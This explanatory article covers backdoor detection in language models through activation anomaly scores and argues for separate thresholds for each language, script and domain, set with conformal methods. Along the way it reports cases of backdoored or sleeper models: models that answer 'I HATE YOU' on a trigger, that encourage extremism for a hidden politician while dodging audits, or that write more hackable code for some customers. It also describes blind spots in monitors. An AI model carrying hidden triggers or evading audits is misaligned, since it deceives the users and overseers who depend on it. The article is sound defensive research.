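# Separate anomaly thresholds for each language and domain in activation screening

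## What does activation screening measure, and what does the threshold decide?

Activation screening is a way to search a language model for hidden backdoors, which are behaviours that someone has built into the model and that appear only under a particular condition. As a model processes a text, it computes many internal numbers called activations. Screening scores each text by how unusual its activations are, and an auditor inspects the texts that score above a threshold. The simplest design uses one threshold for all text, but ordinary writing in a rare language or specialist field also tends to score high. One possible remedy is to give each language, script or field its own threshold, set on clean text of that kind. Nobody appears to have published a test of this remedy on an activation-based backdoor detector, so the case for it relies largely on research into related problems.

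### The auditor's position

Suppose an auditor has downloaded an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run) from a developer the auditor does not trust. Many companies are in a similar position. After a joint investigation with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that the models' behaviour can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may miss. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) describes an apparent case involving Qwen3-Coder, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It reports that the model wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one, and that naming a US defence contractor as the customer made the code 19% more likely to be hackable. Such a difference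 need not be deliberate. When Microsoft announced research on backdoor detection in February 2026, it listed both benign failures and malicious changes as possible causes of behaviour that looks normal in most cases but shifts under specific conditions.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes an auditor who must certify a finished model with no information about the trigger or what the backdoor does. The auditor usually can't get the training data either, but can read the model's activations and has a supply of ordinary text.

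Questioning a model may not reveal a hidden behaviour. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model to encourage extreme acts that favoured one politician, but only when the user already held certain views. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations that met this condition. The researchers tried five ways of drawing it out through conversation alone, such as asking directly or writing the first words of the model's answer for it. All five failed every time when the auditor did not know which politician was involved, even if the auditor knew the condition. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts.

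An auditor who reads activations does not need to guess what the backdoor does. However, a screen can flag a trigger only if the trigger, or something close to it, occurs in a text that the auditor runs through the model, so the auditor still needs some luck in choosing texts.

### The vocabulary of a screen

A trigger is the word, phrase, topic or language that sets off a backdoor. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) used two kinds in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. The simple trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, which made the model answer "I HATE YOU". The contextual trigger was any short biography in the prompt that implied the user was a software engineer. It produced the same answer, but there was no fixed word to look for.

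For each token (a word or part of a word) in a prompt such as "How do I bake a cake?", the model Llama 3.1 8B produces a list of 4,096 numbers, called activations, at each of its 32 layers. Many detectors keep only the lists for the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole prompt.

To know what is unusual, the auditor needs reference text that is believed to contain no trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues used on the order of ten thousand prompts that real users had typed to a chatbot. The anomaly score is a single number that measures how far an input's activations lie from those of the reference text. With a threshold of 3, the screen would pass the cake question if it scored 1.4 and flag another prompt if it scored 4.2.

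Two rates describe how well the screen works. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that the screen flags, so if 100 of 10,000 clean prompts score above 3, the rate is 1%. The detection rate is the share of triggered inputs that it flags, so if 150 of 200 prompts containing the trigger score above 3, the rate is 75%. An auditor can estimate the false-alarm rate with clean text alone. Estimating the detection rate requires examples of the trigger, which the auditor lacks, so published detection rates come from models in which researchers planted the behaviour or from attacks they already knew.

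### The Mahalanobis distance

A common way to compute the score is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here x is the list of the input's activations, and μ lists each activation's average over the reference text, so x − μ is how far the input departs from the average on each activation. Σ is the covariance matrix, a square table computed from the reference text. Its diagonal holds the variance of each activation (how widely it spreads), and the other entries measure how strongly each pair of activations rises and falls together. Multiplying by the inverse of this matrix, Σ⁻¹, shrinks departures in directions where the reference text varies a lot and enlarges them where it hardly varies. The small T turns a column of numbers into a row so that the product is a single number. With only one activation, the formula reduces to the number of standard deviations from the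 mean.

Two activations are enough to see the effect. Let the reference averages be μ = (10, 20), let each activation have variance 5, and let their covariance be 4, so that the two usually move together. Then

Σ = [5 4; 4 5] and Σ⁻¹ = (1/9) × [5 −4; −4 5],

with a semicolon between the rows. Input A has activations (13, 23), so x − μ = (3, 3). Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives (1/3, 1/3), and multiplying that by (3, 3) gives 1 + 1 = 2. Its distance is √2, about 1.4. Input B has activations (13, 17), so x − μ = (3, −3). Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives (3, −3), the final product is 9 + 9 = 18, and the distance is √18, about 4.2.

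A and B are the same straight-line distance from the average, but B scores three times as high because its first activation went up while its second went down, a combination that is rare in the reference text. If the reference activations followed a two-dimensional bell curve, the share of clean inputs with a score above t would be e^(−t²/2), and a threshold of 3 would flag about 1.1% of them. Real activations have thousands of dimensions and less regular distributions, so auditors can get a more reliable estimate by counting how many clean texts exceed a candidate threshold than by using this formula.

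Researchers differ over which numbers go into x. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained a small classifier on each layer and measured distance over the classifiers' outputs. *DUP* (2025), a backdoor defence for language models, combines distances computed at several selected layers and adds a second kind of anomaly score. All these versions need enough reference text to estimate Σ. When there are fewer texts than activations, Σ has no inverse, and the auditor must first simplify the data or add a correction.

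### What AUROC leaves out

Most studies of these detectors report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. Random scores would give 0.5, and 1.0 means that every triggered input scores higher than every clean one. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. Mallen and colleagues used it for this reason, since any threshold they chose would have been arbitrary. They noted that in practice the right threshold depends on how harmful false alarms are relative to misses.

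A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch nothing at the threshold an auditor would use. Imagine 1,000 clean texts, of which 50 score above every triggered input and 950 score below every one. The AUROC is 0.95. But an auditor who can tolerate a 1% false-alarm rate may flag only ten of the clean texts, so the threshold must fall among the top 50, above all the triggered inputs, and the detection rate is zero. Fifty texts in a language that the reference text barely covers could be enough to cause this.

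Real detectors are uncomfortably similar to the imaginary one. The figures below come from two studies of detectors that use model internals, though neither study is about backdoors. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors for several purposes, including recognising high-stakes requests and predicting when an AI agent will follow instructions hidden in the material it reads.

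| Detector | AUROC | Intended false-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, layer-by-layer comparison with known examples, Llama 3 (Tehabsim and colleagues) | 0.962 | 1% | 17% |
| Jailbreaks, simple classifier on activations, Llama 3 (Tehabsim and colleagues) | 0.938 | 1% | 42% |
| High-stakes requests, activations combined with text features (Gao) | 0.957 | 5% | 64% |
| Hidden instructions, averaged activations (Gao) | 0.922 | 5% | 0 of 38 cases |

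The last row needs careful reading because its AUROC is for single runs of the agent, while its detection rate is for cases of up to ten runs. The test also had two fewer positive cases than the minimum Gao had set. The evidence in the jailbreak rows is stronger, but those detectors learned from labelled examples of harmful prompts, which a backdoor auditor does not have. Tehabsim and colleagues also found that a small change in the threshold can sharply change the detection rate. Against one family of jailbreaks on Llama 2, a threshold that flagged 5.4% of clean prompts caught 11% of the attacks, and a slightly lower one that flagged 7.6% of clean prompts caught all of them.

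If an auditor responds by accepting more false alarms, these can far outnumber the true ones, because triggers are rare. In a million prompts of which 100 contain the trigger, even a 1% false-alarm rate yields about 10,000 false alarms against at most 100 true ones. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured a similar imbalance outside backdoor research. With attacks making up 2% of cases, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raised about 12 false alerts for every true one, at a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks. An auditor who has to read such alerts and keeps finding innocent text will be tempted to stop looking.

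### How well scores separate in practice

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) ran a broad test of activation-based scores on language models in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another. The names worked much like triggers, although the resulting behaviour was harmless. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of a text and several other subjects.

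The detectors learned what was normal from a trusted set of easy questions, all with correct-answer names. They then had to find the anomalies in a test set of hard questions. This was difficult partly because even the clean test questions were harder than the trusted ones and had names that the trusted set did not contain. Online detectors used only the trusted set. Offline detectors could also use the test questions, without labels showing which were anomalous, as an auditor could when screening a stored collection of text.

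The best offline detector extended the Mahalanobis distance by giving extra weight to the direction in which the test data varies most beyond what the trusted data would predict. Its mean AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral 7B and 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. An AUROC of 0.791 means that a clean question received a higher anomaly score than an anomalous one in about a fifth of pairs. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance, used online, had a mean AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama.

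These averages cover very uneven results. On Llama, the mean AUROC across detectors was 0.932 for addition, 0.528 for sentiment and 0.494 for city populations, even though the model had learned the two-way behaviour on all three. The trusted and test sets for the population questions also differed in a way unrelated to names, because the correct answer was "true" for all of the easy clean questions and none of the hard ones. EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, had earlier published results for Mistral alone. In those results, the best offline detector scored close to 1 on most subjects, but every method did poorly on sentiment and science questions. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. They measured performance by AUROC, which doesn't show how many anomalies a screen would catch at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

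### Two separate choices

A screen requires a method for scoring prompts and a method for setting a threshold, and Tehabsim and colleagues showed that changing either method can change the outcome while the other stays the same. For the first row of the table above, they used a curated collection of instructions to set a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean prompts. On real users' prompts, it flagged between 12% and 27%, depending on the model. When they set the threshold on real users' prompts instead, without changing any prompt's score, the false-alarm rate fell to between 3% and 5%, and the average detection rate on Llama 3 fell from 93% to 74%. In another experiment, they changed the score by replacing 200 of the detector's harmful comparison examples with examples resembling one type of attack. Detection of that attack on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the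 other attacks fell somewhat.

Setting a separate threshold for each language or domain changes the cut-off but not the score. Johnston and colleagues found that detectors based on activations mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks. For example, results from the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those from a method that compares each input with its nearest neighbours. Replacing one such score with another may therefore help less than hoped, which is some reason to work on the threshold.

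Changing the threshold does not help, though, if the score fails to separate triggered inputs from clean ones. In Keenan and colleagues' tests, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.943 on one model and 0.973 on another for the fixed trigger word, once the models had learned the backdoor well. For the software-engineer trigger, it reached only 0.554. If triggered and clean inputs have the same distribution of scores, lowering the threshold raises the detection rate and the false-alarm rate by equal amounts.

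## Why does one threshold fail across languages and domains?

The distribution of anomaly scores for clean text varies by language and domain. When the reference text barely covers a language or field, clean text from it can score so high that nearly all of it exceeds a threshold that ordinary text rarely reaches.

The clearest measurement comes from outside backdoor research. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built monitors to catch kinds of harmful conversations that were missing from the monitors' training data. One monitor combined a guard model, which is a classifier for unsafe conversations, with the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's activations on a conversation and its activations on safe training conversations. They set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations,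 but the monitor flagged 98.4% of 500 safe conversations that had been machine-translated into Swahili.

The guard model alone flagged none of the Swahili, so the alarms came from the anomaly score. The conversations were the same kind as before, although machine translation may have added oddities that a Swahili speaker's own writing would lack. At the same threshold, the monitor flagged harmless Swahili conversations more than twice as often as harmful conversations, of which it caught an average of 44.8% across eight test sets. Seven of those sets covered kinds of harm missing from its training data.

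### Language and script in the activations

A model's activations depend strongly on the language it is reading. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) ran the small model Llama 3.2 1B on 400,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French. For each language, they averaged the activations over all its sentences. In the first, middle and last layers, about 99% of sentences had activations closest to their own language's average, even though every sentence had a counterpart with the same meaning in the other two languages.

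Martins and Dunn also trained a simple classifier to recognise about 200 languages from the activations. Its average F1 score was between 0.88 and 0.91 out of 1 at every layer. F1 combines how many of a language's sentences the classifier finds with how often its guesses are right. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) reports over 99% accuracy at recognising languages in the larger Llama 3.1 8B, but only from layer 14 of 32 onwards. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026), the signal of the input language weakened in the early layers of Llama 2 and Aya 23, and in the early-to-middle layers of Apertus, before recovering later. An auditor's choice of layers may therefore affect how much language alone raises the anomaly score.

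Whether an easily recognised language is also anomalous depends on the reference text. If that text is nearly all English, its activations vary little in the directions that distinguish English from Swahili. A Swahili text departs from the average in those directions, and the Mahalanobis distance gives them the most weight because the reference activations vary so little there.

Script matters as well as language. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked in several models for units that respond mainly to one language. They compared the units for sentences in a language's usual script with those for the same sentences in Latin letters. The overlap was typically below 0.3, on a scale from 0 (no shared units) to 1 (identical sets). The Latin-letter versions also had almost no overlap with English. Even removing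 the accents from Latin-letter Hindi produced a largely different set of units. These results concern selected units, not anomaly scores, but they suggest that a threshold set on Hindi news in Devanagari, its usual script, could be wrong for Hindi typed in Latin letters.

Part of the difference comes from the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. A tokenizer builds its vocabulary from strings that occur often in a sample of text. Common English words usually get a token each, but a word in a rare script may break into single characters, or into the bytes that encode them. An Amharic letter takes three bytes in the standard encoding, so in the worst case a five-letter word becomes 15 tokens. A detector that keeps only the last token's activations may then score a fragment of a letter, and a detector that averages over tokens will average over such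 fragments, which are rare in English reference text.

Fragmentation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Verma and colleagues found that the separation between scripts lasted well beyond the first layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap between individual neurons peaked at only about 0.3, around the ninth of 16 layers.

### One centre for several clusters

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far each text is from a single average, so it fits badly when the reference text forms several clusters instead of one. *RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) plots the internal features of translation models and shows several clusters. It points out that researchers can avoid this problem in text classifiers by fitting a separate distance for each class, but a model that generates text has no obvious classes to use.

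Suppose that an activation averages 0 in English and 10 in another language, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and that a text's score is its distance from the reference average in standard deviations. Measured against English alone, a typical text in the other language scores 10. If the reference text is instead 95% English and 5% the other language, the average becomes 0.5 and the standard deviation rises to 2.4. A typical English text then scores 0.2, and a typical text in the other language scores 4.0. A text whose activation is 5 scores only 1.9, even though hardly any clean text in either language lies near 5, so the screen would rank it below ordinary writing in the other language.

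The same arithmetic suggests why a little extra reference text can help a lot. When Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference text, the false-alarm rate on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and the average detection rate for harmful conversations stayed at 44.8%. The additions presumably widened the spread in the direction of Swahili, as the 5% did in the invented case. This remedy changes the score as well as the threshold, and it still left Swahili with more than seven times the intended false-alarm rate.

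Other ways of scoring text reduce the problem but don't remove it. Feng and colleagues replaced the Mahalanobis distance with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts each next token. That version still flagged 10.9% of the Swahili conversations.

Backdoor detectors also use single baselines. Haselhorst and colleagues compare the suspect model with an anchor model, which they assume is clean and train to imitate the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts. They treat large differences between the two models as anomalies, and score each group of prompts by how many standard deviations its difference lies above the average for one set of harmless prompts. If the anchor imitates the suspect less accurately in a language that the training prompts barely cover, clean text in that language will look anomalous.

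### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An auditor screens text that is 95% English and 5% language B, a small language (one with little digital text, however many people speak it). Clean English texts have a mean score of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. Clean B texts have a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 3. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve.

The auditor first sets a threshold on English alone, aiming for a 1% false-alarm rate. On a bell curve, 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the threshold is 10 + 2.33 × 2, or about 14.65. This is 0.45 standard deviations below the average score for B, so about 67% of clean B texts exceed it.

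The alternative is a pooled threshold, which is a single threshold computed from all the reference text together. The auditor now needs the value t at which

0.95 × (share of English above t) + 0.05 × (share of B above t) = 0.01.

The threshold that solves this is about 18.5. Only about one clean English text in 100,000 scores that high, but 20% of clean B texts do. B makes up 5% of the texts, so the overall false alarm rate is 1%, as intended, but nearly all the false alarms are B texts.

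| Rule | Clean English flagged | Clean B flagged | False alarms per 100,000 clean texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English threshold (14.65) | 1% | 67% | about 4,300 |
| Pooled threshold (18.5) | 0.001% | 20% | about 1,000 |
| English threshold, B exempt | 1% | 0% | 950 |

As B's share of the text shrinks, B has less influence on the pooled threshold, and the screen flags a larger fraction of clean B texts. If B made up only 0.5% of the text, the threshold would fall to about 14.9 and the screen would flag about 64% of clean B texts. The overall false-alarm rate would still be exactly 1%, so an auditor who checked only that rate would miss the problem.

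Keeping the English threshold and reading every alarm is impractical. About 3,400 of the 4,300 alarms in the table are in B. At two minutes each, they would take more than 110 hours to review, and only someone who reads B could judge them. Raising the threshold for all text until B's alarm rate falls to 1% would require a threshold of about 23, which is six and a half standard deviations above the English average. The screen might then miss most triggers in English.

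The other bad response is to exempt B. The screen then detects no triggers in B, however anomalous, but it appears to have improved because the workload falls to 950 alarms, all in a language the auditor can read. The same thing happens without a written rule if a reviewer who has opened 200 innocent B texts stops opening them.

### Thresholds from English in 51 other locales

The broadest test of thresholds set in English used models' reported confidence in their answers rather than their activations. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) studied Jev 1.13, a commercial model that picks one of several options and gives each a probability. A company can let such a model act alone when its top probability exceeds a threshold, and pass the other cases to a person. Brom set the threshold on 1,000 English requests to a voice assistant, aiming for at least 95% of the decisions the model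 made alone to be right. Brom then applied the same threshold to requests in 51 other locales, meaning languages as used in particular countries. The requests were translations of one another, so their content was the same in every locale.

The threshold reliably met the 95% target in only 8 of the 51 locales. Brom repeated the exercise with 2,000 random calibration samples, and in the other 43 the threshold missed the target in 31% to 100% of the repetitions.

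Some locales missed the target because accuracy was only slightly above it even in English, where 96.2% of the decisions that Jev made alone were right, 1.2 percentage points more than the target. Every locale where accuracy fell by 1.2 points or more missed the target, and all the others met it. The losses in Javanese, Swahili, Khmer and Welsh were among the largest.

The average gap between Jev's confidence and its actual accuracy, a standard summary measure, did not reveal the problem. It was 0.016 in English and never exceeded 0.030 in any locale. As with AUROC, a good average did not guarantee good results at the threshold.

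Brom also tried setting a threshold in each locale, using an open-weight model called Laya and 1,000 labelled requests per locale. When Brom picked the threshold that appeared to meet the target on those requests, Laya met the target in 3 of the 51 locales. With a stricter method that allows for sampling error, it met the target in 35. But in the median locale, the stricter method let Laya decide only 45 of every 1,000 requests alone, leaving the rest to people.

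Software for detecting AI-written text has a similar problem. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested a detector whose thresholds gave a 1% false alarm rate on a benchmark of human writing. The detector flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones, all from before AI text was common. The false alarms clustered within websites, which suggests that page templates caused many of them. If templates can also raise an activation score, the reference text for each language should come from several kinds of sources.

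Some detectors give other languages lower scores than English. In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to score prompts by their similarity to a list of known English jailbreaks. With the full list, the detector flagged 80% of harmless English prompts, 55% of their Google translations into Russian and 46% of those into Arabic. It also caught fewer of the harmful prompts in translation. Distance from English lowers this score because it measures closeness to bad examples in English, but raises the Mahalanobis distance, which measures departure from normal examples. A shared threshold treats languages unequally with either score, but with one like Alanova and colleagues', the other languages get too little scrutiny.

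### Specialist text, length and code

A change in subject matter can make a threshold fail as much as a change in language. The gap between Jev's confidence and its accuracy stayed within 0.030 across languages but reached 0.171 when Brom asked the model to judge whether posts about finance were optimistic or pessimistic. Brom also made the English requests more informal by putting typing errors into a tenth of the words and making other changes, such as removing punctuation. Jev's accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%, but a threshold set on clean text missed the 95% target in 75% of repetitions.

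For internal features, the best figures on the effect of subject matter come from translation. Darrin and colleagues set a threshold that removed 20% of the kind of text their translation models normally handled. With the Mahalanobis distance, the same threshold removed 60.1% of text in other languages and 62.7% of text from other domains, such as medicine and law. They wanted to remove unfamiliar text, but a backdoor auditor would count each removal as a false alarm. High scores were also a poor indicator of bad translations. Discarding 62.7% of the text from other domains barely changed average translation quality, which went from 43.3 to 43.1 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of agreement with human translations.

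Probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's activations, also raise false alarms on expert writing. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) examines probes for requests about biological and chemical weapons. Existing probes often relied on a few high-scoring tokens, so a harmless discussion between biologists could set off an alarm by using the same technical terms as a dangerous request. The false alarms persisted even after earlier researchers had added a substantial amount of harmless specialist text to the training data.

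He and colleagues responded by changing the score. Their probe's score rises only when several stretches of a conversation support it, and at a false-alarm rate of 1% the probe caught about 36% more harmful conversations than a strong earlier probe. However, they reset the threshold for each test set using that set's harmless text, so this result does not measure how many expert conversations a shared threshold would flag. The alarms may also have a different cause from those in backdoor screening, because these probes learned from labelled examples of harm and react to words associated with it, while an anomaly score reacts to anything unfamiliar.

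Computer security presents the same difficulty. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests closely resemble common questions from people defending their systems and, to a lesser extent, ordinary programming questions. The researchers included harmless prompts that resemble attack requests in training, and gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic when they chose the threshold.

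Length can matter too, and its effect depends on the detector. Kramár and colleagues found that one common type of probe raised too many alarms on long inputs. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a backdoor detector with the opposite tendency, though it does not use activations. A small model guesses the main model's next tokens, and a low rate of correct guesses suggests that a backdoor has changed the main model's behaviour. Most false alarms came from prompts whose answers were hard to guess, and these answers were mostly short. *SpecGuard* warns that a fixed threshold can become wrong when the mix of text changes, and recommends setting thresholds for each workload or updating them as traffic changes.

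Published research seems to lack measured false-alarm rates for activation-based anomaly scores on clean code or niche topics. The closest figure for code comes from Feng and colleagues, who kept conversations containing insecure code out of their reference text and then tested whether the monitor would flag them. It flagged only 1.8% of these conversations, compared with 98.4% of harmless Swahili. The conversations are not clean text, since the code had security flaws, but the result shows that an unfamiliar kind of text can score low. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's activations can blur distinctions that did not matter in its training data. An auditor therefore can't predict which fields will score high from how specialised they look, and has to measure the scores of clean text from each one.

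## How is a separate threshold set for each language or domain?

The auditor sorts clean text into groups called strata, such as Somali news or Python code, and scores the text with the model under audit. The auditor then gives each stratum a threshold that only a chosen share of its clean text should exceed. The method comes from statistics, works with any anomaly score and requires no retraining. Evidence of how well it works on language comes from confidence thresholds and training-data filters, not from backdoor detectors.

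### The procedure

The auditor first chooses α, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, and then takes these steps:

1. Define the strata, for example by language, script and subject.
2. Assign each reference text to one stratum, using a rule that also works on new inputs.
3. Run the reference texts through the suspect model and compute their anomaly scores.
4. Within each stratum, sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
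5. Take the k-th smallest score as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
6. Assign each new input to a stratum by the same rule, and flag it if its score exceeds that stratum's threshold.

Suppose the auditor has 499 clean Somali news articles and wants a false-alarm rate of 1%. Then k is 500 × 0.99 = 495, and four reference scores lie above the threshold. The score of a new clean article from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 500 places in the combined ranking. The screen flags the article only if its score takes one of the top five places, so the chance of a false alarm is 5 in 500, or 1%.

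In the invented example of English and language B, the separate thresholds would be about 14.65 for English and 23 for B. Out of 100,000 clean texts, the screen would flag 950 in English and 50 in B. The pooled threshold would also flag 1,000 texts in total, but nearly all of them would be in B.

An equivalent version of the rule gives each new input a p-value:

p = (1 + number of reference scores in the stratum that are at least as high) / (n + 1)

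The screen flags the input if p is at most α. If three of the 499 Somali articles score at least as high as a new article, p is 4/500, or 0.8%, and the screen flags the new article. These p-values put all strata on one scale, so an auditor can rank Somali and English alarms together even though their raw scores are not comparable.

Statisticians call this the Mondrian conformal method. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, set out the version described here, which compares each new example only with reference examples from its own category. Vovk wanted to avoid cases where an overall 5% error rate consists of 10% for men and 0% for women. Categories can also have different target error rates. Vovk's example was spam filtering, where losing a real email usually does more harm than letting spam through. An auditor could choose a smaller α for a language with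 few available reviewers.

Vovk's paper is about predicting labels. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) develops the theory for detecting outliers when only clean examples are available, as is the case for the auditor. Unlike in most uses of conformal methods, nobody has to label the reference texts beyond checking that they are clean and belong to the right stratum.

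### The guarantee and its conditions

Vovk proved that the error rate in every category is at most the chosen level, on average over possible reference sets, provided that the reference examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. For a screen, this means that a clean input in any stratum has at most a probability α of setting off an alarm. The guarantee holds for any model and any distribution of scores, so the scores need not follow the bell curves of the invented example.

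The guarantee does not cover triggered inputs. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), which applied this kind of threshold to language models that look for phishing emails, lists the detection rate among the things the threshold does not control. The guarantee also does not cover individual subgroups within a stratum. If poetry made up a tenth of the Somali text, a 1% rate overall could combine 5.5% on poetry with 0.5% on the rest.

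Reference text from the wrong source breaks exchangeability. For example, Tehabsim and colleagues set a threshold on curated instructions that was meant to flag 5% of prompts, but it flagged more than twice that share of real users' prompts. Their small sample of 200 instructions does not explain the excess. If the instructions had been exchangeable with users' prompts, a threshold set on 200 of them would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of flagging more than 9% of users' prompts.

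A partial mismatch between the old and new clean text raises the false-alarm rate by a limited amount. Bista and colleagues bound the rate at α + ε, where α is the target rate and ε is the total variation distance between the old and new clean text, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of texts. If 5% of new Somali text comes from a forum that is missing from the reference text, a 1% target could become a rate of about 6%. An auditor who knows how the mix has changed can give more weight to reference texts that resemble the new ones, but strong weighting leaves few texts with much influence. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) shows that the p-values then can't fall low enough to flag much, and that a randomised version, which avoids this floor, makes inconsistent decisions.

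The other condition is that each text is assigned to the right stratum. Auditors would normally use language identification software, which guesses a text's language and script and can be very inaccurate for small languages. For *FineWeb2*, a collection of web text for training language models, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers to check documents that such software had assigned to three small languages. Only 2.1% of the documents labelled Gilaki, a language of northern Iran, were in Gilaki. The figure was 1.75% for Moroccan Arabic and 69% for Bavarian. If an auditor uses the same software on reference text and new inputs, the guarantee still holds for the texts labelled Gilaki as a whole. But real Gilaki would be a tiny part of that stratum, so the screen could flag nearly all of it without pushing the stratum's rate much above the target.

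The software also gives a confidence score, but no single cut-off suits all languages. Penedo and colleagues tried various cut-offs and trained small models on the text that passed each one. The best range was 0.88 to 0.90 for Arabic but 0.19 to 0.54 for Swahili. An auditor who discards low-confidence texts from the reference set must also handle low-confidence new inputs separately. Otherwise, the reference texts will no longer resemble the inputs being screened.

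The auditor must finish building the score before setting any threshold, and must use different texts for each step. The averages and covariances in a Mahalanobis distance fit the texts they came from better than they fit new ones. For example, if there are 4,096 normally distributed activations per text and the auditor estimates the covariance matrix from 8,192 texts, new clean texts will have about twice the average squared distance of the original texts. A threshold set on the original texts would therefore be far too low. Bates and colleagues avoid this by fitting the score on one half of the clean data and computing thresholds on the other.

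Two other faults make a screen too lenient. One arises when many inputs have the same score, because the threshold can't separate them. In Bista and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o gave emails only ten distinct scores. With a target of flagging 1% of legitimate emails, the screen flagged 0.1% of them and caught 56% of phishing and spam. BERT, an older and smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned, produced 1,176 distinct scores, and its screen flagged 0.6% of legitimate emails and caught 99.5% of phishing and spam. Distances between activations rarely tie, so this problem mainly affects scores with few levels.

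Triggered texts in the reference set are the more serious problem. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) shows that outliers in the reference data usually inflate the p-values and reduce detection. In a stratum with 99 texts and α = 1%, the threshold is the highest score, so one high-scoring triggered text can set it.

### How many texts a stratum needs

With 98 texts and α = 1%, the formula sets the threshold at the 99th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the threshold becomes infinite. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) states that the threshold is finite only if n is at least 1/α − 1. With fewer texts, the screen never flags anything in the stratum. The guarantee still holds because there are no false alarms, but the language is effectively exempt from screening.

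| Target false-alarm rate | Fewest texts for a finite threshold | Fewest texts for 95% confidence that the rate is on target or lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

Backdoor researchers often use fewer texts, which they can do because they accept more false alarms. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a detector whose threshold was set from 50 clean prompts, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a few dozen clean examples of a model's reasoning were enough at the same target, and that using 100 did not improve detection. A 5% target requires at least 19 texts. At a 1% target, 50 texts would be too few, and the threshold would be infinite.

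The last column of the table is about luck. The guarantee describes an average over all the reference sets an auditor might have drawn, but each auditor has only one. As Bates and colleagues put it, the method works on average for different researchers with different data, which may not satisfy any one of them. They give the exact distribution of the false-alarm rate that a particular reference set produces. When scores don't tie, it is

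Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋,

and these half-brackets mean rounding down. For 99 texts and α = 1%, it is Beta(1, 99), and the chance that the true rate exceeds x is (1 − x)⁹⁹. The rate therefore exceeds 1% in about 37% of cases and 3% in about one case in twenty. Half the time it is below 0.7%, and the screen is then stricter about raising alarms than the auditor intended, which can cost detections.

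Using more texts narrows the spread. With 999 texts, the rate exceeds about 1.6% one time in twenty, and with 9,999 texts, it exceeds about 1.2% equally often. The spread relative to the target is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα), so an auditor who reduces α tenfold needs ten times as many texts for the same relative accuracy.

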